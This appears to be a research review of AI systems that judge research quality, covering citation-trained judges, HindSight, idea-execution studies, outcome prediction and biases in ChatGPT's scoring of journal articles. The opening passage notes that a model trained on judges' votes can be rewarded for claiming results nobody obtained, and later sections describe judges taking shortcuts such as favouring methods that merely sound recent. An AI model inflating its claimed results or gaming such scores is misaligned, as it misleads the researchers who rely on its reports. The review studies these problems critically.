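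The Thinker's abstracts describe results that nobody obtained. One proposes rewarding a model for exploring unusual but promising lines of reasoning, and reports that the method found correct solutions the original model had missed. A voter can't tell whether the method would work. An idea could win because it is better or because its abstract claims more success, so training a model on the outcome can reward it for claiming more.

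The summaries of the votes also mention fashion directly. Gemini 3 Pro preferred the exploration idea partly because it was "better-branded". It preferred another idea, for financial models that keep learning from live market data, partly for its "trending, scalable methodologies", and GLM-5 also credited that idea with fitting current research trends. The voters gave other reasons too, such as an idea being easier to adopt. Catchy names can't be the whole explanation, since two of the three published ideas from before training also had them.

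Researchers could test this by removing the coined names, claimed results and references to popular methods from the Thinker's abstracts, then asking the voters again to see how much of the 81.5% remained. Tong and colleagues report no such test. Training on an imperfect score usually makes the score's faults worse, so the Thinker's ideas may depend on these features more than ordinary papers do.

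### The case for citations

Citations still have advantages as a label. A reviewer gives an opinion after a few hours with a paper, whereas a researcher who cites a method has often used it. The judge's correct choices included the papers on Open3D, a software library for three-dimensional data, and N-subjettiness, a measurement physicists use to identify particles at the Large Hadron Collider. Both papers have many citations because other people found them useful, and usefulness is a large part of importance.

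Tong and colleagues also appeal to Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the combined verdict of qualified judges. Combining verdicts should cancel out personal quirks like those of the individual raters in TASTE and LMCA, unless people cite a paper because everyone else does. Citations are also much easier to collect in large numbers than expert ratings. HindSight, another test of AI judges, relies on them too.

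The paper acknowledges several limits. Taste may also include judging whether an experiment is feasible and recognising distinctive ideas. Some important papers get few citations at first, and the controls can't remove every bias in citation counts. The judge sees mainly titles and abstracts, and nobody has carried out the Thinker's ideas.

Citations can also understate the value of alignment research. A finding that leads one laboratory to delay a dangerous model could matter enormously but get few citations. Some alignment work is published as essays and company posts, which citation databases may miss. A judge trained on citations would probably be most useful for finding tools and methods that many researchers could use, and least useful for neglected problems, because few researchers work on them and could cite the results.

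### Citations and replication

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citation counts for 80 papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. A paper counted as replicated if a repeat of its experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. If citations reflected soundness as well as popularity, the papers that replicated should have had more.

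Experts had bet on the outcomes before the replications, and papers they expected to fail also had more citations. So specialists could see warning signs, yet the papers had passed peer review. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. They couldn't test this directly because they had no data on rejected papers.

In a 2024 blog exchange also titled *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Carol Ting and the blog's author object to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's division of papers into replicable and non-replicable by whether one repeat crossed a threshold. The study also used a measure without a threshold, the size of the effect in the repeat relative to the original. The result pointed the same way, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.057). The blog's author also criticises the press release, which reported 153 more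 citations as "153 times more".

A commenter on the blog offers a simpler explanation. Surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more interest, so they would be cited more and fail to replicate more often even if reviewers treated every paper alike. Another commenter worries that replicators pick famous papers that look doubtful. This is less of a problem here because the three projects set out to cover all the experimental papers in certain journals over a fixed period.

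Selection by journals could matter more. If a journal accepts papers that are either very interesting or very reliable, the interesting ones it publishes will be less reliable on average, even if the two qualities are unrelated among submissions. The negative relationship might therefore not hold for preprints, which Scientific Judge was trained on.

The relationship also depends on the sample. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge the gap is small and not significant in the psychology project alone. Arslan's *Revised* (2019) found practically no difference among 99 studies from that project (p = 0.98). *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also concludes that citations do not predict whether a finding will replicate. These results are better evidence that citations fail to identify reliable findings than that citations favour unreliable ones.

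Even if citations were simply unrelated to replication, they would be a seriously weak label. Given one paper that would replicate and one that would not, a judge that perfectly predicted citations would pick the one that replicates half the time, the same as guessing. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found that only 49% of 164 papers replicated. These are social-science experiments, and machine learning results may be easier to check because others can often rerun the code. But the citation label itself would still not train a judge to prefer results that pass the check.

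Citations respond somewhat to failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change after a failed replication, and only 12% of the later citations they examined mentioned the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, used a larger sample of 228 psychology papers and estimated an average decline of 14%, which grew over time. A decline of that size would barely affect a judge trained on total citation counts.

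### AI reviews and later citations

An AI reviewer's scores may track citations even if nobody trained it to predict them. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine openly available models review machine-learning papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS. They compared the models' scores with human reviewers' scores and, for some of the papers, with what happened after publication.

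| | Human reviewers | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after five years | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Disruption | −0.09 | −0.21 |

*Correlations between review scores and later outcomes, from Akella and colleagues.*

When the models saw only abstracts, their scores correlated with the human scores at 0.15 at most. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, therefore matched later citations more closely than any model matched human reviewers in that test. It was also slightly better than human reviewers at identifying papers that would reach the top 1% for citations, scoring 0.600 to their 0.573 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Neither the model nor the reviewers are much use for picking out individual papers, and another model scored only 0.526.

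The AI reviewers may have detected merit that people missed, or the models may have learned during training which papers had become well known, since the papers date from 2017 to 2023. Unlike Tong and colleagues, Akella and colleagues don't report a test on papers newer than the models. They suggest that the models may respond to clear writing, wide reading of the literature or trending topics, but they didn't test these explanations.

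The second row of the table is more worrying for neglected research. Disruption measures whether later papers cite a work instead of the earlier work it built on, or cite both. Human reviewers gave slightly lower scores to disruptive papers, and gpt-oss-120b marked them down more. A judge that prefers work extending an established line of research could agree more with citations but be worse at recognising a new direction. However, disruption is also calculated from citations, and a low disruption score doesn't mean a paper is fashionable.

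The models also scored papers far too high. Their average scores for full papers ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. The errors were largest for the papers people rated worst, typically 4.5 to 6.2 points for papers with human scores of 3 or below, compared with about one point or less for papers rated 7 or above. Telling two of the models that most papers deserve between 4 and 7, and letting them reason for longer, reduced the average error by 0.75 points for one and 0.94 for the other, but did not bring their rankings of the papers closer to the human rankings.

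## HindSight and follow-up experiments: judges' scores checked against later results

Researchers can also use citations to test a judge that was not trained to predict them. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose research ideas using literature from before June 2023, and had an AI judge score them. Jiang then checked whether researchers later published similar work, and how well that work did.

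### How HindSight scores an idea

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas, 20 on each of ten machine-learning topics, one of which was alignment and safety. For half of the ideas, the model first read an earlier paper. It then identified an open problem and proposed a method, and it could look up other papers at both steps. For the other half, it got only the topic's name and a request for an idea.

Jiang compared the ideas with the titles and abstracts of 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025, measuring similarity much as Tong and colleagues did for their pairs on similar topics. A paper matches an idea if it is among the 20 most similar papers and has a similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper *p* then has an impact score:

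> h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

Here c(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most cited gets 1. v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's HindSight score is the highest h(p) among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

Suppose an idea matches two papers. One appeared at a leading conference and has 1% of the top paper's citations, so it scores 0.406. The other appeared elsewhere and has 20% of the top paper's citations, so it scores 0.12. The idea gets the higher score, 0.406, nearly all of which comes from the conference. This was probably typical, because the median score of the ideas based on literature was 0.403.

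Taking the highest score also favours ideas in crowded areas. If a fifth of all papers appear at leading conferences, an idea that matches three papers has about a 49% chance that at least one is from a leading conference, and an idea that matches nine has an 87% chance. The ideas based on literature had 9.0 matches on average, and the others had 3.3.

### Where the judge and HindSight disagreed

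The judge, Qwen3-32B, scored each idea three times from 1 to 10 on four criteria.

| | Ideas based on literature | Ideas based on a topic name |
|---|---|---|
| HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Ideas with a match | 81% | 42% |
| Judge: overall quality | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge: novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge: expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge: feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

*Averages for 100 ideas of each kind, from Jiang.*

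The ideas based on literature had HindSight scores 2.5 times as high as the other group's, but the judge's overall scores were almost the same for both groups. On the separate criteria, the judge rated the ideas based on literature as more feasible but less novel and less likely to have an impact, and these differences roughly cancelled out in the overall score.

The ratio of 2.5 depends a good deal on the similarity threshold Jiang chose for counting a match. At a threshold of 0.93, nearly every idea had a match and the ratio was 1.1, while at 0.965 it was 3.8. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well. Most of the gap comes from how many ideas in each group had a match. Among those that did, the averages were about 0.37 and 0.28, a ratio of only 1.3. The ideas based on literature did better at every threshold, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its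 size.

The model's training data may also have included some of the later papers. Llama's training data runs to December 2023, six months into the period whose papers it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang calls this a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the data to end before that period began. One of the successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that came out in August 2023 and had 1,397 citations. The same model wrote both sets of ideas, so this overlap may not explain the gap between them, but giving the model a relevant paper could have made it more likely to recall later work.

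Among the ideas based on literature, the judge's ratings of novelty correlated negatively with the HindSight scores (−0.29), as did its ratings of expected impact (−0.22). Its feasibility ratings correlated positively (0.25). For the other 100 ideas, the correlation with novelty was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance. Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

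However, a perfect judge of novelty could produce the same negative correlation. An idea that repeats familiar work will resemble many later papers, since most later papers also stay close to familiar work, and an original idea will resemble few. Matching the ideas against papers from before June 2023 as well could separate the two explanations. An idea that resembles many later papers but few earlier ones has anticipated later work, whereas an idea that resembles many papers from both periods may only describe an established line of research.

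### Grand framing and popular topics

Jiang also looked at ideas that the judge rated above the median but that had low HindSight scores, 26 of them based on literature and 34 not. Jiang describes them as "grand but vague" and says they propose "holistic frameworks" or "unified approaches". One proposed a game-theoretic framework for alignment in systems of several AI agents. The judge gave it 8.0 out of 10, but it matched no later paper, and Jiang considers it too broad to be a publishable contribution. A much more specific idea, for making image generators more efficient, got 7.33 and matched a paper with 53 citations.

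The number of overrated ideas is about what chance would produce. Of the 100 ideas based on literature, 43 had high scores from the judge and 60 had low HindSight scores. If the two were unrelated, about 26 ideas would have had both (0.43 × 0.60 × 100), and Jiang found 26. By these counts, the judge's overall score was uninformative about HindSight's, and the evidence that the judge favoured grand framing comes from Jiang's reading of the examples. The judge's scores were also very close together. An idea that Jiang presents as correctly rated highly got 7.67, and one point less in one of the three scorings would have made it 7.33.

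HindSight's score for the alignment example could also be wrong. A score of zero may mean that nobody pursued the idea within 30 months, or that the people who did published it as an essay outside Jiang's collection. Researchers may simply have neglected alignment among several agents. But if the proposal was as vague as Jiang suggests, it gave researchers little to test, and a good judge should have marked it down for that.

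The judge's overall scores had slightly negative correlations with HindSight in both groups, neither distinguishable from zero. A judge that favoured popular topics should have tended to agree with HindSight, because HindSight rewards ideas that resemble what researchers went on to publish and cite, which Jiang acknowledges as a "conformity bias". The judge's errors, if they were errors, suggest that it favoured ambitious framing more than popular topics.

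The study is a weak test of whether topic affects judges' scores, though. Jiang chose ten topics that each had at least 50 papers before the cutoff and 100 after it, so there were no neglected topics to compare with popular ones. The experiment would not reveal whether a judge rated every idea about language-model agents above every idea about an obscure problem.

### Stronger judges and claims that are hard to check

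Jiang's only judge was Qwen3-32B, which is weak by current standards. *InsightPro* (2026) compared several judges with three human experts on 72 AI-written ideas. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of similar size, had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts. GPT-6 Astra's was 0.59, about as high as the experts' agreement with one another. On soundness, however, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, and the experts agreed less on soundness than on anything else. Jiang's results might be quite different with a current judge, although agreeing with experts is not the same as predicting what will work.

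Experts do seem to value the concreteness that Jiang's judge overlooked. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts chose between AI-written proposals, and the systems they rated highly for overall quality were especially likely to be rated highly for specificity too. Length might explain a little of this, since specific proposals tend to be longer and the experts chose the longer of two proposals from similarly rated systems in 53–59% of comparisons.

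A judge may overrate vague ideas even when it can search the literature. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) started with early versions of 26 research ideas and compared two later versions of each. One was the version the researchers went on to carry out, with its results removed. The other was a language model's untested rewrite of the early version, produced in one attempt. A judge that saw only these two texts preferred the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10. In the other three, its choice depended on the order of the texts. On novelty alone, it preferred the researchers' version by 19 to 3.

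When the judge could search for earlier work and check each claim of novelty, that lead shrank to 13 to 9. The search found related papers for the researchers' specific claims, but some of the rewrite's claims were too general to match anything, so the judge accepted them. The change is small enough to be due to chance, but the judge's explanations support this account. HindSight instead penalizes vague ideas, because it gives an idea that matches nothing a score of zero. Li and Chen recommend that a judge treat a claim with no match as unsupported. In a smaller pilot, their judge had also counted an idea's own citations as evidence that somebody else had thought of it first.

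### Carrying out the ideas

HindSight uses later papers as a substitute for trying the ideas. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) instead recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas, randomly assigning each researcher one on a topic they had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method.

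Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Human reviewers had scored the same ideas as proposals in an earlier study, so Si and colleagues could compare the proposals' scores with the papers' scores.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
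| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

*Average review scores out of 10, from Si and colleagues.*

The AI ideas scored higher on all four criteria as proposals but lower on all four as finished projects. The final differences between the two groups could be due to chance when each project counts once, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell more on every criterion.

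Scores for individual proposals were also weak predictors of how the projects would turn out. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. With so few projects, either correlation could be off by about 0.4, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The correlation for excitement scores among the AI ideas was −0.32.

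The reviewers' comments help explain the change. When they read a proposal, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be worth accepting at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that it might also teach nobody anything. Once there were results, almost all reviewers discussed them and noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poor choices of metric that few had mentioned before.

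Some proposals also gained credit for ambitious plans. One AI idea, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate the model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted the lack of human ratings as a weakness. Researchers made the same kind of change to six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so ambitious plans explain only a small part of the result.

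People gave all these scores, so the study doesn't test an AI judge directly. But an AI judge that learned to predict the reviewers' proposal scores perfectly would have preferred the AI ideas and been wrong about how well they worked. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, and only six of the projects were about safety. The results might differ for larger projects or for ideas from current models.

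### Predicting which idea will work

A judge trained on experimental results might avoid the reviewers' mistakes. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the label is the method that won on more of them. The judge reads a description of each method with the results removed.

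Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 newer pairs, counting an answer as correct only if it picked the winner in both orders. The trained model scored 77%, and GPT-4.1 without training scored about 51%. Wen and colleagues call 51% no better than guessing, but random guessing would score only 25% under this rule, as it would for Scientific Judge. The untrained model may therefore have had some ability to pick winners and lost points for inconsistency.

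Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The sample is small, but it gives no sign that experienced researchers can predict these results well from descriptions alone.

Wen and colleagues tested their judge for several biases related to fashion. When they added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing methods, the judge stayed about as accurate. Its accuracy was also similar whether the older or the newer method had won. The judge was not misled by mathematically complex methods that didn't work, though the human experts often were, much as Eriksson's readers had been impressed by the nonsense equation.

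They then had a language model suggest other features that the judge might favour, and kept 289 of them for testing. On average, the judge was right on 81% of pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 69% where the loser did. Part of this difference is expected, because the language model found the features by looking at what the judge preferred, but the difference also means that training on real results had not removed every shortcut. The judge had some preference for complex and highly specialised methods.

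The hardest test used the projects that Si and colleagues' researchers had carried out, which were still unpublished when GPT-4.1 was trained. The judge had to predict whether each new idea had beaten the standard method it was compared with. It was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well roughly one time in twelve.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did something similar with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small, 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% after training, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. On leaderboards outside language processing, their best version scored only 49%, close to GPT-5's 46%. Much of what it had learned therefore did not carry over.

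Most of the trained models were biased towards newer methods on the easiest pairs. One version, which had to explain its choices, increasingly gave superficial reasons, such as an idea being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods usually do win on leaderboards, so favouring them is a useful shortcut there. But if a laboratory used such a judge to choose between proposals that were all new, it might just get the one that sounded most like recent papers.

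These labels are better evidence of whether a method works than citations or reviewers' opinions. But only ideas with a measurable goal, such as a defence against jailbreaks, can have them, which excludes work like a proposed definition of agency. The labels also don't measure importance, since a method can win on a benchmark that hardly matters.

### What current models can predict

Newer models can make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to machine-learning programs. Five models then predicted each new score from the old score, the idea and the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Its predictions shared about half of their variation with the real results (R² = 0.49), and for 82% of the ideas it correctly predicted whether the score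 would improve or get worse. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38 and predicted the direction correctly for 76%.

If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the idea that a judge picks as the most promising of many will have, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's advantage over an average one. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is 70%. It could be lower in practice, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and a harmful change may be easier to spot than the best of several changes meant to help. Accuracy varied by task, with an R² of 0.94 for identifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

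The models didn't favour their own ideas. Their predictions for their own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than other models' predictions, after allowing for each model's general optimism. Self-preference was much stronger when models ranked answers to medical questions. Perhaps models favour their own work less when they predict a number that an experiment will check than when they judge which answer is better.

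*IdeaScientist* (2026) objects that the result of any such test depends on both the idea and how well somebody carries it out. Bansal and colleagues checked this by having two models implement the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58. The exceptions included open-ended ideas that left important choices to whoever wrote the code, so the objection probably matters more for vague proposals. It probably also matters more for projects like Si and colleagues', which take a person a hundred hours.

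A judge can also run small experiments before it chooses. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used language models to decide which of a research agent's candidate solutions to run in full. This raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the judge could run pilot experiments first. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes later work by Si and colleagues in which a search guided by experimental results beat the alternatives. In that work, using the results as a training reward was riskier because it could make a model's ideas less varied.

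Models that can predict results don't necessarily prefer original experiments. In Kanke's study of follow-up experiments, models forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold set in advance. Their average squared error was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for always predicting the usual success rate. But models ranking experiments they had not proposed tended to favour obvious ones, meaning those a model would also suggest after reading only the original paper. Their first choices were less likely than a random pick to both go beyond the paper and be non-obvious.

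Favoring obvious follow-ups is almost the opposite of the preference for grand ideas that Jiang described. These models were newer, and they ranked small experiments that had to be specific enough for another agent to run, which left little room for grand framing. The AI auditors that saw the results also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so the judges may have been right to prefer them. But two of the three auditors were among the models that had ranked the experiments.

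## AI scores for published journal articles: effects of wording and topic

Small samples made it hard to tell what the judges of research ideas were responding to. Two larger studies had AI judges score a total of more than 170,000 published journal articles, enough to look for patterns in wording and topic. Both used the criteria of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national research assessment.

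### The criteria and the missing scores

For the 2021 assessment, 157 universities and other institutions submitted their best work from 2014 to 2020. Two experts in the field gave each article a single score, from one star (recognised nationally) to four (world-leading). They considered its originality, significance and rigour, which correspond roughly to novelty, importance and soundness.

Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*, turned the assessors' guidelines into a prompt. ChatGPT scored each article five times from its title and abstract, and Thelwall averaged the scores. The organisers of the assessment had destroyed the experts' scores for individual articles to keep them private, so Thelwall compared ChatGPT's score for each article with the experts' average for all the journal articles from the same department. If a department's four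 articles got 4, 3, 3 and 2 stars, each counts as a 3.

ChatGPT's scores correlated positively with these averages in 33 of 34 subject areas, and in 21 they correlated more strongly than long-term citation rates did. But the averages don't show differences between articles from the same department. A judge that matched the experts on every article would correlate with the averages only as strongly as the experts' own scores do, and ChatGPT's correlation was stronger than that in one subject area. Thelwall suggests that ChatGPT may be better at assessing departments than articles, for example because it gives high scores to a strong department's speciality regardless of the article's quality. In that case, a preference for certain topics would look like skill at judging quality.

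### Complex wording

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, applied several measures of readability to the abstracts of 99,277 REF articles. One was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

> grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word has a grade of 13.5. At 2.0 syllables per word, the grade rises to 15.8. Zheng's study of conference reviews distinguished technical terms that the research needs from long words that the author chose to impress people, but the formula treats them alike.

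More difficult abstracts went with higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 subject areas, but with higher departmental averages in only nine. In six areas, including philosophy, they went with lower departmental averages. This contrast could be partly due to the averaging, which weakens any relationship between an article's wording and its quality. In six health and life-science fields, however, Kousha and Thelwall also had experts' scores for 500 individual articles.

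| | ChatGPT, 500 articles | Experts, 500 articles | ChatGPT, all articles | Departmental averages, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 | 0.353 | 0.069 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 | 0.185 | 0.003 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 | 0.285 | 0.071 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 | 0.244 | 0.057 |
| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.113 | 0.013 |
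| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 | 0.322 | 0.177 |

*Correlations between the complexity of an abstract's wording and its scores, from Kousha and Thelwall.*

It is unclear which measure of complexity these figures describe. The study labels them as syllables per word, but its text gives the same figures for the biology articles as a whole (0.113 and 0.013) as Flesch–Kincaid grade results. Another of its measures shows a similar contrast in clinical medicine, with 0.306 for ChatGPT and 0.150 for the experts.

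Complex wording correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts' in every field, although the gap in biology could be due to chance. An expert's score is noisier than an average of several ChatGPT scores, which would weaken its correlation with wording. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap in clinical medicine. If experts favored complex wording as much as ChatGPT's scores did, noise could reduce the experts' correlation from 0.329 to 0.124 only if two independent sets of expert scores correlated at about 0.14 (0.124² ÷ 0.329²). The correlation between the two NeurIPS committees' scores was higher, at 0.586.

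So ChatGPT and the experts probably responded differently to something associated with complex wording, though not necessarily to the wording itself. In medicine, an article about gene expression usually has longer words than one about patients' experiences of a hospital, so a preference for the first topic would look like a preference for long words. An edit test could distinguish between these two preferences.

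In several medical and scientific fields where ChatGPT gave higher scores to complex abstracts, the relationship between complexity and citations was weaker and usually negative, so ChatGPT wasn't simply favouring the most cited articles. It had no general preference for length, since longer abstracts got higher scores in 22 subject areas but lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine, where the correlation was −0.311.

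### Claims to be new

AI judges may also give higher scores to abstracts that say the work is original. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched almost the same set of articles for 282 phrases such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". About 17% of the abstracts contained at least one, and these scored on average 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher than the others, depending on the broad area of research.

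In health and life sciences, abstracts with these phrases scored 0.116 higher for originality but only 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. ChatGPT therefore seems to have counted the claims mainly towards the criterion they were about. That is reasonable if the claims are true, but ChatGPT had only the title and abstract, so it could hardly have checked whether an "innovative approach" was innovative.

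In 33 of 34 subject areas, the articles with novelty phrases also tended to rank higher with ChatGPT than their departments' averages would suggest. This may be because researchers describe original work as original. A departmental average can't show which of the department's articles are more original, so even a perfect judge might produce this pattern.

### Favoured and disfavoured topics

*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) looked for topic preferences in AI scores for 73,489 articles published between 2020 and 2023 in 15 life-science journals from one publisher. Two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each article five times using the REF criteria. Thelwall divided the articles at the median score and tested whether each word appeared more often in one half than in the other.

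The test compares the counts with those expected if the word had nothing to do with the score. Suppose a word appears in 87 of 1,000 higher-scoring abstracts and 32 of 1,000 lower-scoring ones. Without any relationship, we would expect about 59.5 in each group. For the abstracts with the word and those without it, the test adds up

> χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

which gives 27 here. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only one time in 20. Thelwall tested thousands of words, some of which would pass that threshold by luck, and therefore applied a correction that makes it stricter.

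| Word | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5 | 39.1 |
| cells | 18.1 | 11.0 |
| gene | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| novel | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| virus | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| patients | 24.1 | 30.7 |
| objectives | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| hospital | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| questionnaire | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| students | 0.4 | 1.8 |

*Percentage of titles and abstracts containing each word, by GPT-OSS-120B's score, from Thelwall.*

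GPT-OSS gave higher scores to research on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to surveys and to research on patients and students. But its scores were most strongly linked to style. The word "we", sometimes in phrases like "Here we show", was associated with high scores, and headings such as "Objectives" and "Methods" with low ones.

These differences could reflect quality. If the journal *Viruses* is more selective than the others, its articles should score higher. Thelwall therefore repeated the test within each journal, where this explanation doesn't apply. "We" was linked to higher scores in 11 of the 15 journals, "novel" in five, "gene" in four and "viruses" in two. "Patients" was linked to lower scores in six, "students" in three and "questionnaire" in two. The evidence on topics is weaker within journals, partly because each journal has far fewer articles than the full set.

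The articles the AI judge favoured might be better than others in the same journal. Earlier work that Thelwall cites suggests that human experts also give lower scores to surveys, education research and studies of patients. The judge may also have been following its instructions. The REF's extra criteria for health and life sciences, *Main Panel A supplementary criteria*, include "contribution to theory-building", which a study of how a gene works is more likely to offer than a survey of dental students. However, an earlier comparison with departmental averages found that ChatGPT-4o mini favoured genetics and similar subjects over clinical studies more than the experts did.

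Articles on popular topics could still score poorly. Covid-19 was a very popular subject in these years, yet when Thelwall grouped the articles by similarity, those on Covid-19 and health had some of the lowest scores, while those on viruses in general had the highest. In the journal *Cancers*, machine learning was among the lower-scoring subjects. Researchers may have produced many hurried papers on Covid-19, in which case the low scores were deserved. Thelwall didn't measure each topic's popularity, but the results don't look like a general preference for popular topics.

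### When two models disagree

These articles had no expert scores, so Thelwall couldn't compare the models with people. But when two models disagree about the average difference between topics, at least one of them must be biased. Suppose one model scores virus articles 0.3 stars above machine-learning articles on average, and another scores them only 0.1 above. The second model is biased if experts would put the difference at 0.3, the first is if they would put it at 0.1, and both are if they would put it anywhere else.

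Thelwall subtracted Gemma's score for each article from GPT-OSS's and looked for words associated with large or small differences. This accounts for one model giving higher scores overall. Relative to Gemma, GPT-OSS gave higher scores to research on viruses and genomes and to abstracts that mentioned China. Gemma gave relatively higher scores to machine learning and randomised trials.

However, subtracting one model's scores from the other's doesn't correct for one model spreading its scores more widely. GPT-OSS's average scores for the 15 journals ranged from 2.21 to 2.69, and Gemma's from 2.46 to 2.84. If both models ranked virus research equally highly but GPT-OSS's scores were more spread out, the difference would still be larger for virus articles. This could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. For example, articles that mentioned "prevalence" tended to get low scores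 from Gemma but not from GPT-OSS, so the two models ranked them differently.

One possible reason Thelwall gives for the disagreement over machine learning does involve fashion. GPT-OSS is the newer model, and language models had partly replaced traditional machine learning by the time it was trained. The disagreement could equally arise because Google trained Gemma on more computing papers. If the first explanation is right, the topics a judge scores highly would depend on when its developers trained it, and a laboratory that switched to a newer judge could unintentionally change which topics score well.

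Comparing the two models can reveal only biases they don't share, and the two mostly agreed. For both, the ten words most strongly linked to high scores included "we", "here", "novel", "cells" and "virus". If experts would not have favoured virus research at all, both models were biased in the same direction, and subtracting one score from the other would hide most of that bias.

### Scores from abstracts alone

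The same argument applies when one model reads the same articles in two forms. Abstracts omit detail, so a judge's scores for single articles should change when it reads the full text. Across a whole topic, though, the changes should roughly cancel out if neither set of scores is biased. The changes did not cancel out for GPT-OSS, which scored machine-learning articles relatively higher from abstracts alone and articles on food quality relatively lower. Thelwall suggests that models can't properly assess complex methods and guess from the detailed description that they are good.

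AI scores based on full texts don't clearly match expert ratings any better than scores based on abstracts. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, tested three models on 58 articles from one university department, which had rated them privately. The models' scores correlated moderately with the department's ratings whether the models were given the abstract or the whole article. The sample was too small to show which worked better.

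This is suspicious because the soundness of a study depends largely on details that don't fit in an abstract, such as how the researchers chose their participants and which comparisons they left out. A judge that made good use of those details should agree with experts more closely after reading them. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models guess a score instead of evaluating the research. Some of the models' reviews support this, including one based on an abstract that criticised an article for omitting details about its sample and methods, although the full text included them.

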